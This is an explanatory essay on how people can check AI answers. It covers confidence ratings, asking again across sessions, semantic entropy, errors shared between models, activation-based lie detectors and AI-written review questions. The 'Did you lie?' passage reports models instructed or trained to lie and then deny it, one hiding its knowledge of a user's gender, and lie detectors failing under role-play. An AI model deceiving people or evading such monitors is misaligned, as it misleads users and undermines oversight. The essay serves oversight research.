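Asking the model to rate its confidence as a number avoids suggesting a different answer, and the reviewer can use the rating to decide which answers to check. The rating is useful for this only if it is higher when the model is right.

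The confidence scores in the Certainty Robustness benchmark are hard to interpret. A model that gave an answer a confidence of 80 gained 80 points if right and lost 80 if wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest total, 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer treat as a sign of good calibration. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by giving a confidence of 100 on every answer.

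Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 7,876 and 8,543. They would have scored 6,200 and 6,600 by always saying "100", so their stated confidence must have been higher on average when they were right. But these two models also gave up the most right answers when challenged.

A better measure is how often the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *EarthRecord* (2026) reports this score for recent models that used satellite images to answer questions about changes in land.

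| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Score | Right when confidence was below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 57% | 0.79 | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86% | 73% | 0.76 | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89% | 80% | 0.79 | 81% |

All three models were usually more confident when they were right, but GPT-6.1 Sol was more confident in its wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 was in its right ones. A reviewer therefore can't use the same confidence cut-off for both.

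Checking only the least confident answers would miss many errors. Out of 1,000 answers, GPT-6.1 Sol would give about 43 with confidence below 70%, and about 8 of those would be wrong. It would give about 546 with confidence of at least 90%, and about 13 of those would be wrong. The low-confidence answers are still the best place to start, because each one is much more likely to be wrong.

Results vary with the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.96 and 0.94 on trivia. However, each answered only 99 questions, and the DeepSeek model got about nine wrong, so its score depends on few errors. In Lee's matching task, confidence was slightly higher for right answers in one model, lower in three, and unrelated to accuracy in the other two.

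*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers by models from six companies. The models had stated a confidence of about 80 or more for 72% of these answers and below 50 for only 9%. A reviewer who checked only answers with confidence below 50 would have caught about one in eleven of these errors.

Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which people and four models predicted how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and identifying drawings, then estimated how well they had done. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people appeared to adjust their expectations afterwards. A colleague who says "I found that harder than I expected" may therefore be giving the reviewer useful information that the models in this study didn't provide.

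## Asking again in other ways to find contradictions

A model's stated confidence is part of its output, like the answer itself. A reviewer can also test whether the model answers consistently by asking again. Suppose a model says that a small town's bridge opened in 1932. The reviewer starts a new conversation, asks the same question and gets 1934. Even without knowing anything about the bridge, the reviewer can tell that at least one of the dates is wrong.

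Police interviewers also look for contradictions, and psychologists have tested several ways to produce them. These methods target people who are lying, so they may not work on a model that is simply mistaken.

### How interviewers catch liars

People are poor at detecting lies by watching and listening. On average, they classify 54% of truths and lies correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. *Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues) argues that interviewers should instead ask questions that are harder for liars to answer than for people telling the truth.

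One approach is to ask something the liar hasn't prepared for. In a 2009 experiment by Vrij and others, pairs of people claimed to have had lunch together in a restaurant, but only some had. All of them had time to prepare before an interviewer questioned each person alone. Predictable questions such as "What did you do in the restaurant?" didn't help, because the lying pairs had agreed on a story. The interviewer also asked where the nearest other diners had sat and asked each person to sketch the room. The liars had to make up these details separately, so their answers matched less well. Comparing the partners' answers to these questions identified up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

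That figure comes from comparing answers after the interviews. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested whether interviewers themselves could spot the liars. Ten interviewers questioned 120 students. Half had fetched boxes from a building across campus, and half only pretended they had. The table counts a verdict of "lying" as a flag.

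| Type of question | Liars flagged | Truth-tellers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| Unexpected, about planning the task | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| Unexpected, about places and times | 55% | 25% | 2.2 |

Questions about places and times look best, but even with those, the interviewers' overall accuracy was 65%, which was not significantly better than chance. With only 40 interviews of each type, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Other people who later read transcripts did better when the questions were unexpected. Contradictions may be easier to see on paper than in conversation, so reviewers have a reason to compare a model's answers side by side.

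The second approach is the strategic use of evidence, in which interviewers hold back something they know. Say a security camera filmed a suspect's car on Sunday afternoon. The interviewer asks what the suspect did that afternoon, then whether anyone drove the car, and only later mentions the film. An innocent person will probably mention the drive, while a guilty one may deny it, contradicting the film. In an experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and others, interviewers trained in this method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained ones.

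Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, consider this the best-supported method for human interviewers. They also note that the interviewer needs reliable independent evidence, and that innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too.

### What still applies when the model is mistaken

Both methods assume that a liar knows the truth and has to keep a false story consistent. A model that is mistaken about the bridge's date isn't hiding the right one, so it has no reason to avoid a subject. We also can't assume that unexpected questions are harder for it when it is wrong.

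Invented details tend to vary with models too. The lying pairs disagreed about the other diners because they had no shared memory to fix the answer. A model that hasn't learned a firm answer about the bridge may still give a plausible date, and a different one next time. Asking in separate conversations is like questioning partners in separate rooms, because the model in one can't see what it wrote in the other.

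But a wrong answer can also be consistent. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, report that liars in earlier studies were no less consistent than truth-tellers across repeated interviews, presumably because they stuck to the same story. A model trained on many web pages with the wrong date may repeat that date just as consistently, as would an honest witness who misremembers.

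The strategic use of evidence depends less on the answerer lying, because it compares an answer with an outside fact. Interviewers hold the fact back because a liar would change the story to fit it, while reviewers hold it back because a model may change its answer out of sycophancy. For example, a reviewer who has a photograph of traffic on the bridge in 1930 should ask how people crossed the river that year before mentioning the photograph.

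### Ten fresh answers

Researchers have automated the first of these ideas. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, generates several responses to the same prompt and checks whether they are consistent. One difficulty is that two responses can use different words for the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, deals with this by grouping responses by meaning:

1. Ask the question several times, each time in a new session.
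2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "1932" and "It opened in 1932" belong together. "The 1930s" doesn't, because it follows from "1932" but doesn't imply it.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p.
4. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the answers are more spread out:

H = −Σ p ln p

Suppose ten sessions give 1932 six times, 1934 three times and 1929 once. The entropy is:

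−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

A reviewer can get much of the benefit without the formula by asking the question again in three new sessions. If the model says 1932 in 60% of sessions, the chance that all three repeat it is 0.6³, or 22%, so the reviewer will see a different date 78% of the time. That falls to 27% if the model gives a different date in only one session in ten.

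Answers can disagree because the question is ambiguous, rather than because the model is guessing. For example, if a bridge opened to pedestrians in 1932 and to cars in 1934, both years may be right answers to "When did the bridge open?"

Newer methods extract more information from the same samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes one method that estimates how many possible meanings a small sample has missed, and others that use the probabilities the model assigned to each word. The version of semantic entropy in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for error detectors, also uses probabilities, giving more weight to answers the model was more likely to produce. People using an ordinary chatbot can't usually see these probabilities. *From Tokens to Semantics* notes that errors a model makes confidently every time remain hard to identify even when the probabilities are available.

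### Changing the question

Repeating a question word for word repeats anything in the wording that misled the model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that some of the consistency in models' multiple-choice answers came from the position of the options. A reviewer who gives a model several options should therefore change their order when asking again.

A reviewer can also vary the question by asking about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If a model accepts both statements in separate sessions, it must be wrong about one, and the reviewer can tell this without knowing which number is larger. For the bridge, the pair could be "It opened before 1933" and "It opened in 1933 or later".

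This test misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two answers are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues studied false claims that two models both accepted. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors.

Reviewers can also ask about something the answer implies, much as an interviewer might ask someone suspected of lying about a restaurant meal where the other diners sat. Suppose the model says a bridge opened in 1932, and a flood damaged the bridge in 1953. Reviewers could ask how old the bridge was when the flood hit. An answer of 21 years fits the 1932 opening, while 19 years suggests 1934. They should ask in a new session that doesn't include the original date, since the model could otherwise work out the age by subtraction.

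A second model can generate these questions. In *LM vs LM*, a 2023 paper by Cohen and colleagues, one model generates a claim and another acts as its examiner. The examiner generates questions about the claim, follows up on the replies, and then assesses whether they are consistent with it. The reviewer doesn't have to think of the questions, but the examiner still has to detect the contradiction. If it has learned the same error, it may treat consistent wrong answers as confirmation.

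### Wrong the same way every time

All of these methods can fail when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error "self-consistent" if a model repeats it in each of 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

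Asking again may become less useful as models improve. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors and gives the same wrong answer every time in 20 of them, asking again could expose up to 80% of its errors. If a larger model makes only 50 errors but still repeats those same 20, the maximum falls to 60%.

Tan and colleagues also measured how often semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores are almost inevitable, because an error that never varies has zero entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

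Ding shows how often models can confidently repeat an answer on hard questions. As part of a course, 53 people asked models from the GPT-4.1 family multiple-choice questions, repeating each one 50 times. The results below are for graduate-level science questions. The last three columns are calculated from the published averages, with agreement below 80% counted as a flag.

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of those, majority answer wrong | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
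|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 54% | 24% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 29% | 17% | 1.7 |

GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than the smaller model, but it was no more accurate. When at least 80% of its answers to a question matched, the majority answer was still wrong almost half the time. Answers with low agreement were more likely to be wrong, but they accounted for only 29% of the errors.

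Different wording often didn't help either. The participants wrote their own prompts, but on 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried. Most questions were tried by only a few people, so more varied wording might have changed some of these answers.

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these questions were hard enough that it got about half of them wrong. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence. On easier questions, a model's repeated answers should be wrong far less often.

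### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If one model keeps repeating an error, the reviewer can put the question to a different model. This helps less when the two models share more errors, and findings on how many they share seem to conflict.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

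In contrast, Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another developer shared only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors. The figures are compatible because the first two studies counted only cases where both models were wrong, while Tan's figure also includes questions that the second model got right. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors. If the second gets 80 of those questions right and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the other 20, the two models share only 12 errors.

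A reviewer mainly needs to know how many of the first model's errors the second will miss. Gorbett and colleagues use a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, the average the researchers found for models' written answers, both would accept about 2.1%. The second model would then miss 21% of the first one's errors instead of 5%. It would still be a useful check, but a much weaker one than if the errors were independent.

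Choosing a model from another developer may matter less than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues tested models using their internal activity instead of their written answers. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, close to the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. The order reversed when the researchers read the activity another way. Tan and colleagues also found that when they used a second model to help detect errors, its size mattered more than its family.

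Taking a vote among many models doesn't reliably catch wrong answers. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

Multiple-choice questions may make a group of models look more capable than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice science questions that every model got wrong, but it did find some when the same material required free-form answers. On those questions, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have found the right one.

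### "Did you lie?"

Some errors may be deliberate, meaning the model gives a false answer but would give the true one in another setting. A reviewer will learn little by asking "Did you lie?" in a chat, because an honest model, a mistaken one and a lying one could all answer "No".

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use the same question but don't rely on the reply. Their detector reads the model's internal activity as it writes "yes" or "no". To train it, they told models to answer questions about cities honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and then asked whether they had lied. An honest model and one that lied and denies it both answer "No", so the detector has to tell them apart by their internal activity.

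The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score 0.50. The detector scored 0.81 when models were following instructions to lie, but 0.65 on models trained to hide something. One of these models used feminine grammar when translating a user's words into French but denied knowing the user's gender. Two older detectors fell to 0.52 and 0.50 on the models trained to hide something.

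A different method did best on the trained models, with a score of 0.82. It had another model read the first model's written reasoning and judge whether the first model was lying. It did well partly because the researchers kept only test cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Three months later, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reported another weakness. The researchers had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and tested eight earlier detectors. When the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, the "Did you lie?" detector on Llama 3.3 70B ranked a true answer above a false one 90% of the time. This fell to 33%, worse than chance, when both kinds of answer followed the same instruction to play a character.

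The detector may have partly learned to recognise whether an answer follows instructions. In another test, where the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it, the detector ranked the right answer higher only 14% of the time. The researchers then trained a new detector on examples in which following instructions meant giving a false answer. It scored 98% on the test with shared characters, but it might still fail in situations they didn't think to test.

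Even a perfect lie detector would miss an honest mistake, because it detects conflicts between what a model says and what the model otherwise treats as true. If a model wrongly gives 1932 as the date in every setting, there is no conflict to detect.

### Working from the text alone

Reviewers who can't see a model's internal activity can still read any reasoning it shows and compare its answers across sessions. They should turn off any memory feature first, so that earlier conversations don't influence the new ones. For a long report, it makes sense to ask separately about each of the few details that the decision depends on, without pasting in the report.

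If the reviewer is deciding whether the bridge is old enough for a heritage grant, they could ask the model for the opening date in three new sessions and for the bridge's age at the time of the flood in a fourth. They should also ask the most accurate other model available. If the answers conflict, the reviewer should look for the date in the town's records rather than accept the most common answer, which may be wrong.

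If every answer is 1932, the only evidence for the date is still the models' answers. A fact the reviewer already knows can provide a stronger test. For example, they might have an old newspaper report that names the mayor who opened the bridge, and a list of when each mayor held office. They could ask the model who opened the bridge without mentioning the report. If it gives a different name, the reviewer has a reason to check the date, although the model could be wrong about the mayor and right about the year. If it gives the right name but that mayor left office in 1930, the date of 1932 is probably wrong, even though every answer agreed on it.

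## Questions written by an AI for the reviewer

Suppose a school opens a breakfast club, and the head asks a model whether it has helped. The model answers yes, because pupils who attend get better marks than pupils who don't. The marks are correct, and the head can't see a problem. A second AI system could offer a verdict ("this argument is weak") or an explanation ("the two groups may have been different from the start"). It could also ask the head, "Did these pupils already get better marks before the club opened?" The head can look up last year's marks, and if the answer is yes, the pupils' higher marks don't show that the club helped.

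An AI can write new questions for every answer, which should help reviewers who don't know a subject well enough to guess where an error might be. These questions come after the answer and concern its flaws, unlike the clarifying questions Zheng and colleagues tested, which come before the answer and concern what the user wants. Questions about flaws have worked well when the AI already had the location of the flaw, but they didn't help when a model had to write them about its own answers.

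### Turning an explanation into a question

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some participants got no feedback, some got an AI's explanation of whether the reasoning held up, and some got the same information phrased as a question.

In one example from Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, participants read a statement that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity, because Britain had repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill meant that no other government action could work. A reader who stops to answer will probably see that it doesn't. The question doesn't address the statement's factual error, since the law that came out of the bill is still in force, but participants only had to judge the logic.

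People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for one flawed statement, that violent video games cause aggression because a player stabbed someone after losing a game. About half of the participants accepted the reasoning when they read it without a question. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player meant that all players would be aggressive, 70% spotted the flaw. These figures are secondhand and cover a single statement, so they indicate the size of the effect only roughly.

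The gain was in accuracy on invalid statements, so the hit rate rose. How useful that is depends on the false alarm rate. If people went from rejecting 50% of flawed statements to rejecting 70%, and rejected 25% of sound ones throughout, the likelihood ratio of a rejection would rise from 2 to 2.8. If their rejection of sound statements also rose, from 25% to 35%, the ratio would still be 2, and the questions would only have made people more likely to reject statements in general. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want more information before deciding, which could be a sign of better judgment or of a greater tendency to reject.

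The AI in this experiment was always correct about which statements were flawed and where. Its questions were therefore hints, much like the multiple-choice assumptions that nearly revealed the planted errors in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. A reviewer with access to such an AI could ask it directly whether a statement was flawed.

Even so, the wording of the feedback mattered. The explanations came from the same infallible system and were more direct about what was wrong, yet people did worse with them than with the questions. Perhaps people were more convinced of a flaw when they found it themselves. Microsoft recommends the technique to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them on their own users.

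### Systems that have to find the flaw

A tool for everyday use has to find the flaws itself and will sometimes question sound reasoning. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a program that checks the arguments in a person's essay. A model first picks out each claim and the reasons for it, then judges whether each reason supports its claim. In one version, a chatbot asks the writer about one weak argument at a time, for example how a particular reason supports the claim. It adds a reminder to the essay only after the writer has stated the problem.

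On a sample of 100 pairs of sentences with known answers, the model judged the logic correctly 87% of the time. Suppose an essay has 20 links between reasons and claims, two of them faulty, and the model misjudges 13% of each kind. It will question about 1.7 of the faulty links and 2.3 of the 18 sound ones, so more than half of its questions will be about sound reasoning. The likelihood ratio is still 6.7, which is high for a review question. But a writer who expects every question to point to a mistake, as in the experiment with the infallible system, may change arguments that were already good.

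The 87% figure measures the model's performance rather than its users'. Only seven people tried the program, four with the chatbot and three with a version that highlighted errors directly. The researchers collected their impressions. One said the chatbot "let me think for myself", while another complained about a question that the next few sentences of the essay answered.

A browser extension in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) does something similar for comments in online forums. Its model detects fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%, and the extension then poses questions and suggests web searches. The 18 people who tried it became more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. That cynicism could easily lead to underreliance, since people can become more cynical without getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

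### Provocations

Other researchers have tried provocations, short critical prompts displayed beside an AI's suggestions. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes an AI that critiques people's work instead of doing it for them, asking where their arguments are weak and what they have assumed.

Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested the idea on 24 people making shortlists, a task like choosing which job applicants to interview. An AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates, and in one version each factor came with a "provocation", a warning of up to two sentences about its risks, limits or biases. If the AI suggested years of experience, the provocation might point out that this favours older applicants. The researchers concluded that provocations can prompt people to think critically about both the task and their own thinking. People's reactions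 depended on factors such as the urgency of the task, their expertise, and whether they could act on the criticism.

The study examined how people experienced provocations, and a shortlist rarely has a single right answer, so the study can't show whether provocations help people catch errors. Every suggestion also came with a provocation, so only the content of a provocation could help people decide which suggestions to doubt.

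von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, argue that the content should come from the field in question. They draw on two tools that they had tested on about a dozen people each. One asks museum visitors and other art lovers about paintings, such as whether their interpretation changes if they know that the artist was working during a revolution. The other helps software designers find privacy risks, and phrases its suggested remedies as questions. The researchers suspect that simply asking "Why?" would have worked less well, but they didn't compare the two.

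They observed that people who knew the subject sometimes found the questions condescending, while some novices treated the tools as experts and gave the tools' suggestions too much weight. So the reviewers who most need an AI's questions may also be the least able to recognise a bad one.

Two other studies did measure decisions. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people made decisions first with AI advice alone and then with an added feature. When that feature was a set of reflective questions written by AI, they became more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice, although users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Because the questions always came second, practice may explain some of the improvement. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced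 overreliance and made decisions more accurate, but it isn't clear how much of that came from the reflection.

### Six questions for every answer

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test. The paper studies scalable oversight, which means methods for letting people check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks, with 12 on each of contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

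Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions in each subject. Participants adjusted their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. The prompt described the answer as possibly true or false, and required questions that people could settle by searching the internet and that would help them choose between the two options. The model also labelled each question as high, medium or low priority.

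In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues give an example. Participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 chose *klaku*, on the grounds that *krixa* means "scream". Its research questions included these:

- What is the exact translation of *klaku*? (High priority)
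- What is the exact translation of *krixa*? (High priority)
- Does the phrase for "can only" mean what it should? (Medium priority)
- Is there another way to express the sentence that would be more accurate than either option? (Low priority)

A participant could answer the first two questions with a dictionary, and the answers are directly relevant to the choice. The third is about wording that both translations share, so it can't favour either of them. The fourth is about a better translation that isn't one of the options, which doesn't help anyone choose between the two. The prompt included an instruction to leave out questions like the last two.

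The questions didn't improve accuracy.

| | With six questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages and how much the scores varied, runs from about three points worse with the questions to about one point better, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

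In the first wave, people with the questions did significantly worse. In the second, the researchers paid a bonus of $15 for each right answer and let people stop when they thought more research wouldn't help, and the difference disappeared. The bonus may have made everyone more careful, but the second wave was also smaller, and the researchers hadn't planned to analyse the waves separately.

The questions did have one small effect on confidence. When the model was right, people with the questions moved towards its answer slightly less than people without them, but when it was wrong, both groups moved towards it equally. So the questions seem to have made people doubt right answers more, but not wrong ones.

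Neither group did better than the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every answer without checking. The researchers also had ten people use only web searches, without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more than those in the main experiment. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while another two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the model's answer may have pulled both strong and weak participants towards the model's accuracy.

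### Most of the questions pointed the wrong way

To find out why the questions didn't help, the researchers showed experts the 12 items that GPT-4 got wrong. The experts judged which of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They didn't see the priority labels. The counts below add up their judgements by subject.

| Subject | Useful, out of all questions | Useful, out of high-priority questions |
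|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 6 of 18 | 5 of 10 |
| Evidence law | 8 of 18 | 5 of 8 |
| Lojban | 4 of 18 | 3 of 12 |
| Surgery | 10 of 18 | 9 of 13 |
| Total | 28 of 72 (39%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |

Every item had at least one useful question, but participants had to pick out the useful ones themselves. On these figures, someone who had time for only two of the six questions and chose them at random would miss all the useful ones on 37% of the items. Trying all six in 20 minutes would leave just over three minutes for each, and many would take much longer to research properly.

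The priority labels helped somewhat. The model labeled 79% of the useful questions and 48% of the others as high priority, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Participants would have done well to start with the high-priority questions, though about half of those weren't useful. For Lojban, which most participants presumably knew nothing about, three-quarters of the high-priority questions weren't useful.

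### Growing surer of wrong answers

In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, when people had a financial reason to be careful. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

Participants' notes suggest how it happened. One person used all the research questions on a medical item and found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so they concluded that the AI was right. Another checked whether the answer to each research question agreed with the model's answer, reasoning that a mismatch could mean a mistake, but found no mismatch even though the model was wrong.

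Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but it may be very weak. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would expose 30% of the model's wrong answers and would never cast doubt on a right one. If a reviewer starts out 75% confident in an answer (odds of 3 to 1) and the research finds nothing, their confidence should rise to 81% (3 to 0.7). If the research would expose only 10% of wrong answers, it should rise to just 77%.

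Some increase in confidence is therefore reasonable, even though the answer will sometimes be wrong. Recchia and colleagues think confirmation bias was also involved, and that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, someone who confirms that *krixa* means "scream" has checked one claim, but the rest of the model's reasoning could still be mistaken. The experiment can't separate bias from reasonable updating, because nobody knows how likely the research was to expose each error.

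A list of questions may make this worse, because people who finish all six may feel they have tested the answer thoroughly. But people without a list also became surer of wrong answers, so the list can't be the main cause.

### Questioning the model directly

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people question a model themselves. They gave 192 people four questions each from the same subjects. Participants recorded a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. They had instructions on how to cross-examine the model, including starting new conversations to look for contradictions, but couldn't look anything up.

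The model alone was right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 69% afterwards, which was still significantly worse than the model. A second group also saw arguments the model had written for both answers, and 73% of their final answers were right. That wasn't significantly different from the model alone, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned comparison between the two groups.

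The arguments may have helped when the model was wrong, which is when a reviewer most needs help. In those cases, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they found no similar benefit from written research questions in the main experiment.

The results also show why questioning the model lowered accuracy. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of them got it right, a hit rate of about 38%. The overall accuracy implies that participants also gave wrong answers to about 103 of the 576 questions the model got right, a false alarm rate of 18%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, similar to that for people who answer before seeing the AI's answer. But because the model was usually right, participants lost more right answers than they gained.

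In 20 of the 72 successes, the model stated the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from its replies, or both. So cross-examination can catch wrong answers, but it won't expose an error that the model repeats consistently.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of asking questions on 72 new problems. With the best participant's conversations, it got 84.9% right instead of the usual 75%. Those conversations were long, which may have helped mainly by making the model work through each problem in more steps. That score was also the best of 192, so it will look impressive partly by chance.

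### Did questioning help in the earlier study?

These results were less encouraging than those of Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In that study, people who talked to a model did better than people alone or the model alone. One task used multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and the other used questions about long stories that participants had only five minutes to consult. The instructions encouraged people to ask the model for quotations, for the best arguments for and against each option, and for criticism of its own replies. Bowman and colleagues thought this sort of questioning had contributed to the gains.

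Recchia and colleagues obtained the conversations and found a different pattern. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation at least once, as the instructions suggested, were also less likely to be right. On the story questions, the number of messages made no difference.

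This doesn't show that asking more questions made people less accurate. People probably asked more when a problem was difficult, and they would have been more likely to get those problems wrong however long the conversation was. To find out whether longer conversations reduce accuracy, researchers would have to randomly assign how many messages each person could send.

The pattern suggests another explanation for the original gains. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose each question has four options, a person knows 40% of the answers, and the model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer.

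| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Person alone, guessing when unsure | 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55% |
| Model alone | 60% |
| Person answers what they know and accepts the rest | 40% + (60% × 60%) = 76% |

The combination easily beats both, even though the person never evaluated any of the model's answers. If a better model also knows everything the person knows, and is still right on 60% of the rest, it will score 76% by itself and the person will add nothing. Recchia and colleagues chose specialist subjects partly to rule out this strategy. It also wouldn't have worked on the stories, because nobody knew the plots in advance. That may be why the length of the conversation made no difference there. But the strategy therefore can't explain the gains on the story questions, so useful questioning may have contributed to them.

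### When the AI's questions are worth following

An AI's question corrects an error only if it points at the flaw, the reviewer answers it correctly, and the reviewer then acts on the answer, so the chances of these three steps multiply. If a question points at the flaw 95% of the time, reviewers answer it correctly 80% of the time, and they act on the answer 90% of the time, it will correct 68% of errors. The experts put the first figure at 39% for GPT-4's questions. If we guess 40% for correct answers and 70% for acting on them, those questions will correct only 11% of errors.

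The logic experiment made the first two steps easy. The AI had the location of the flaw, and the statement contained everything people needed to answer the AI's question. In the experiment on law, surgery and Lojban, the model had no indication that its answer was wrong, and participants had to look for evidence in fields they hardly understood. The two results are therefore compatible, and most reviews of an AI's answer to a specialist question will be more like the second experiment.

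Another difference is that the AI in the logic experiment questioned statements it hadn't argued for, while GPT-4 questioned its own answers. GPT-4's questions may therefore have reflected the same gaps in knowledge as its answers. A different model might have asked better questions, and so might a current one, since GPT-4 is now several generations old. But a better model will also make fewer and possibly subtler errors, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment with one.

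Before doing any research, reviewers can drop the questions that would get the same answer whether the model was right or wrong. For the breakfast club, "What are the benefits of a good breakfast?" will bring up plenty of support whether or not the club has raised anyone's marks. The answer to "Did these pupils already get better marks?" could be yes or no, and the head can find out from the school's records.

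## Critiques, debates and smaller questions when the model knows more

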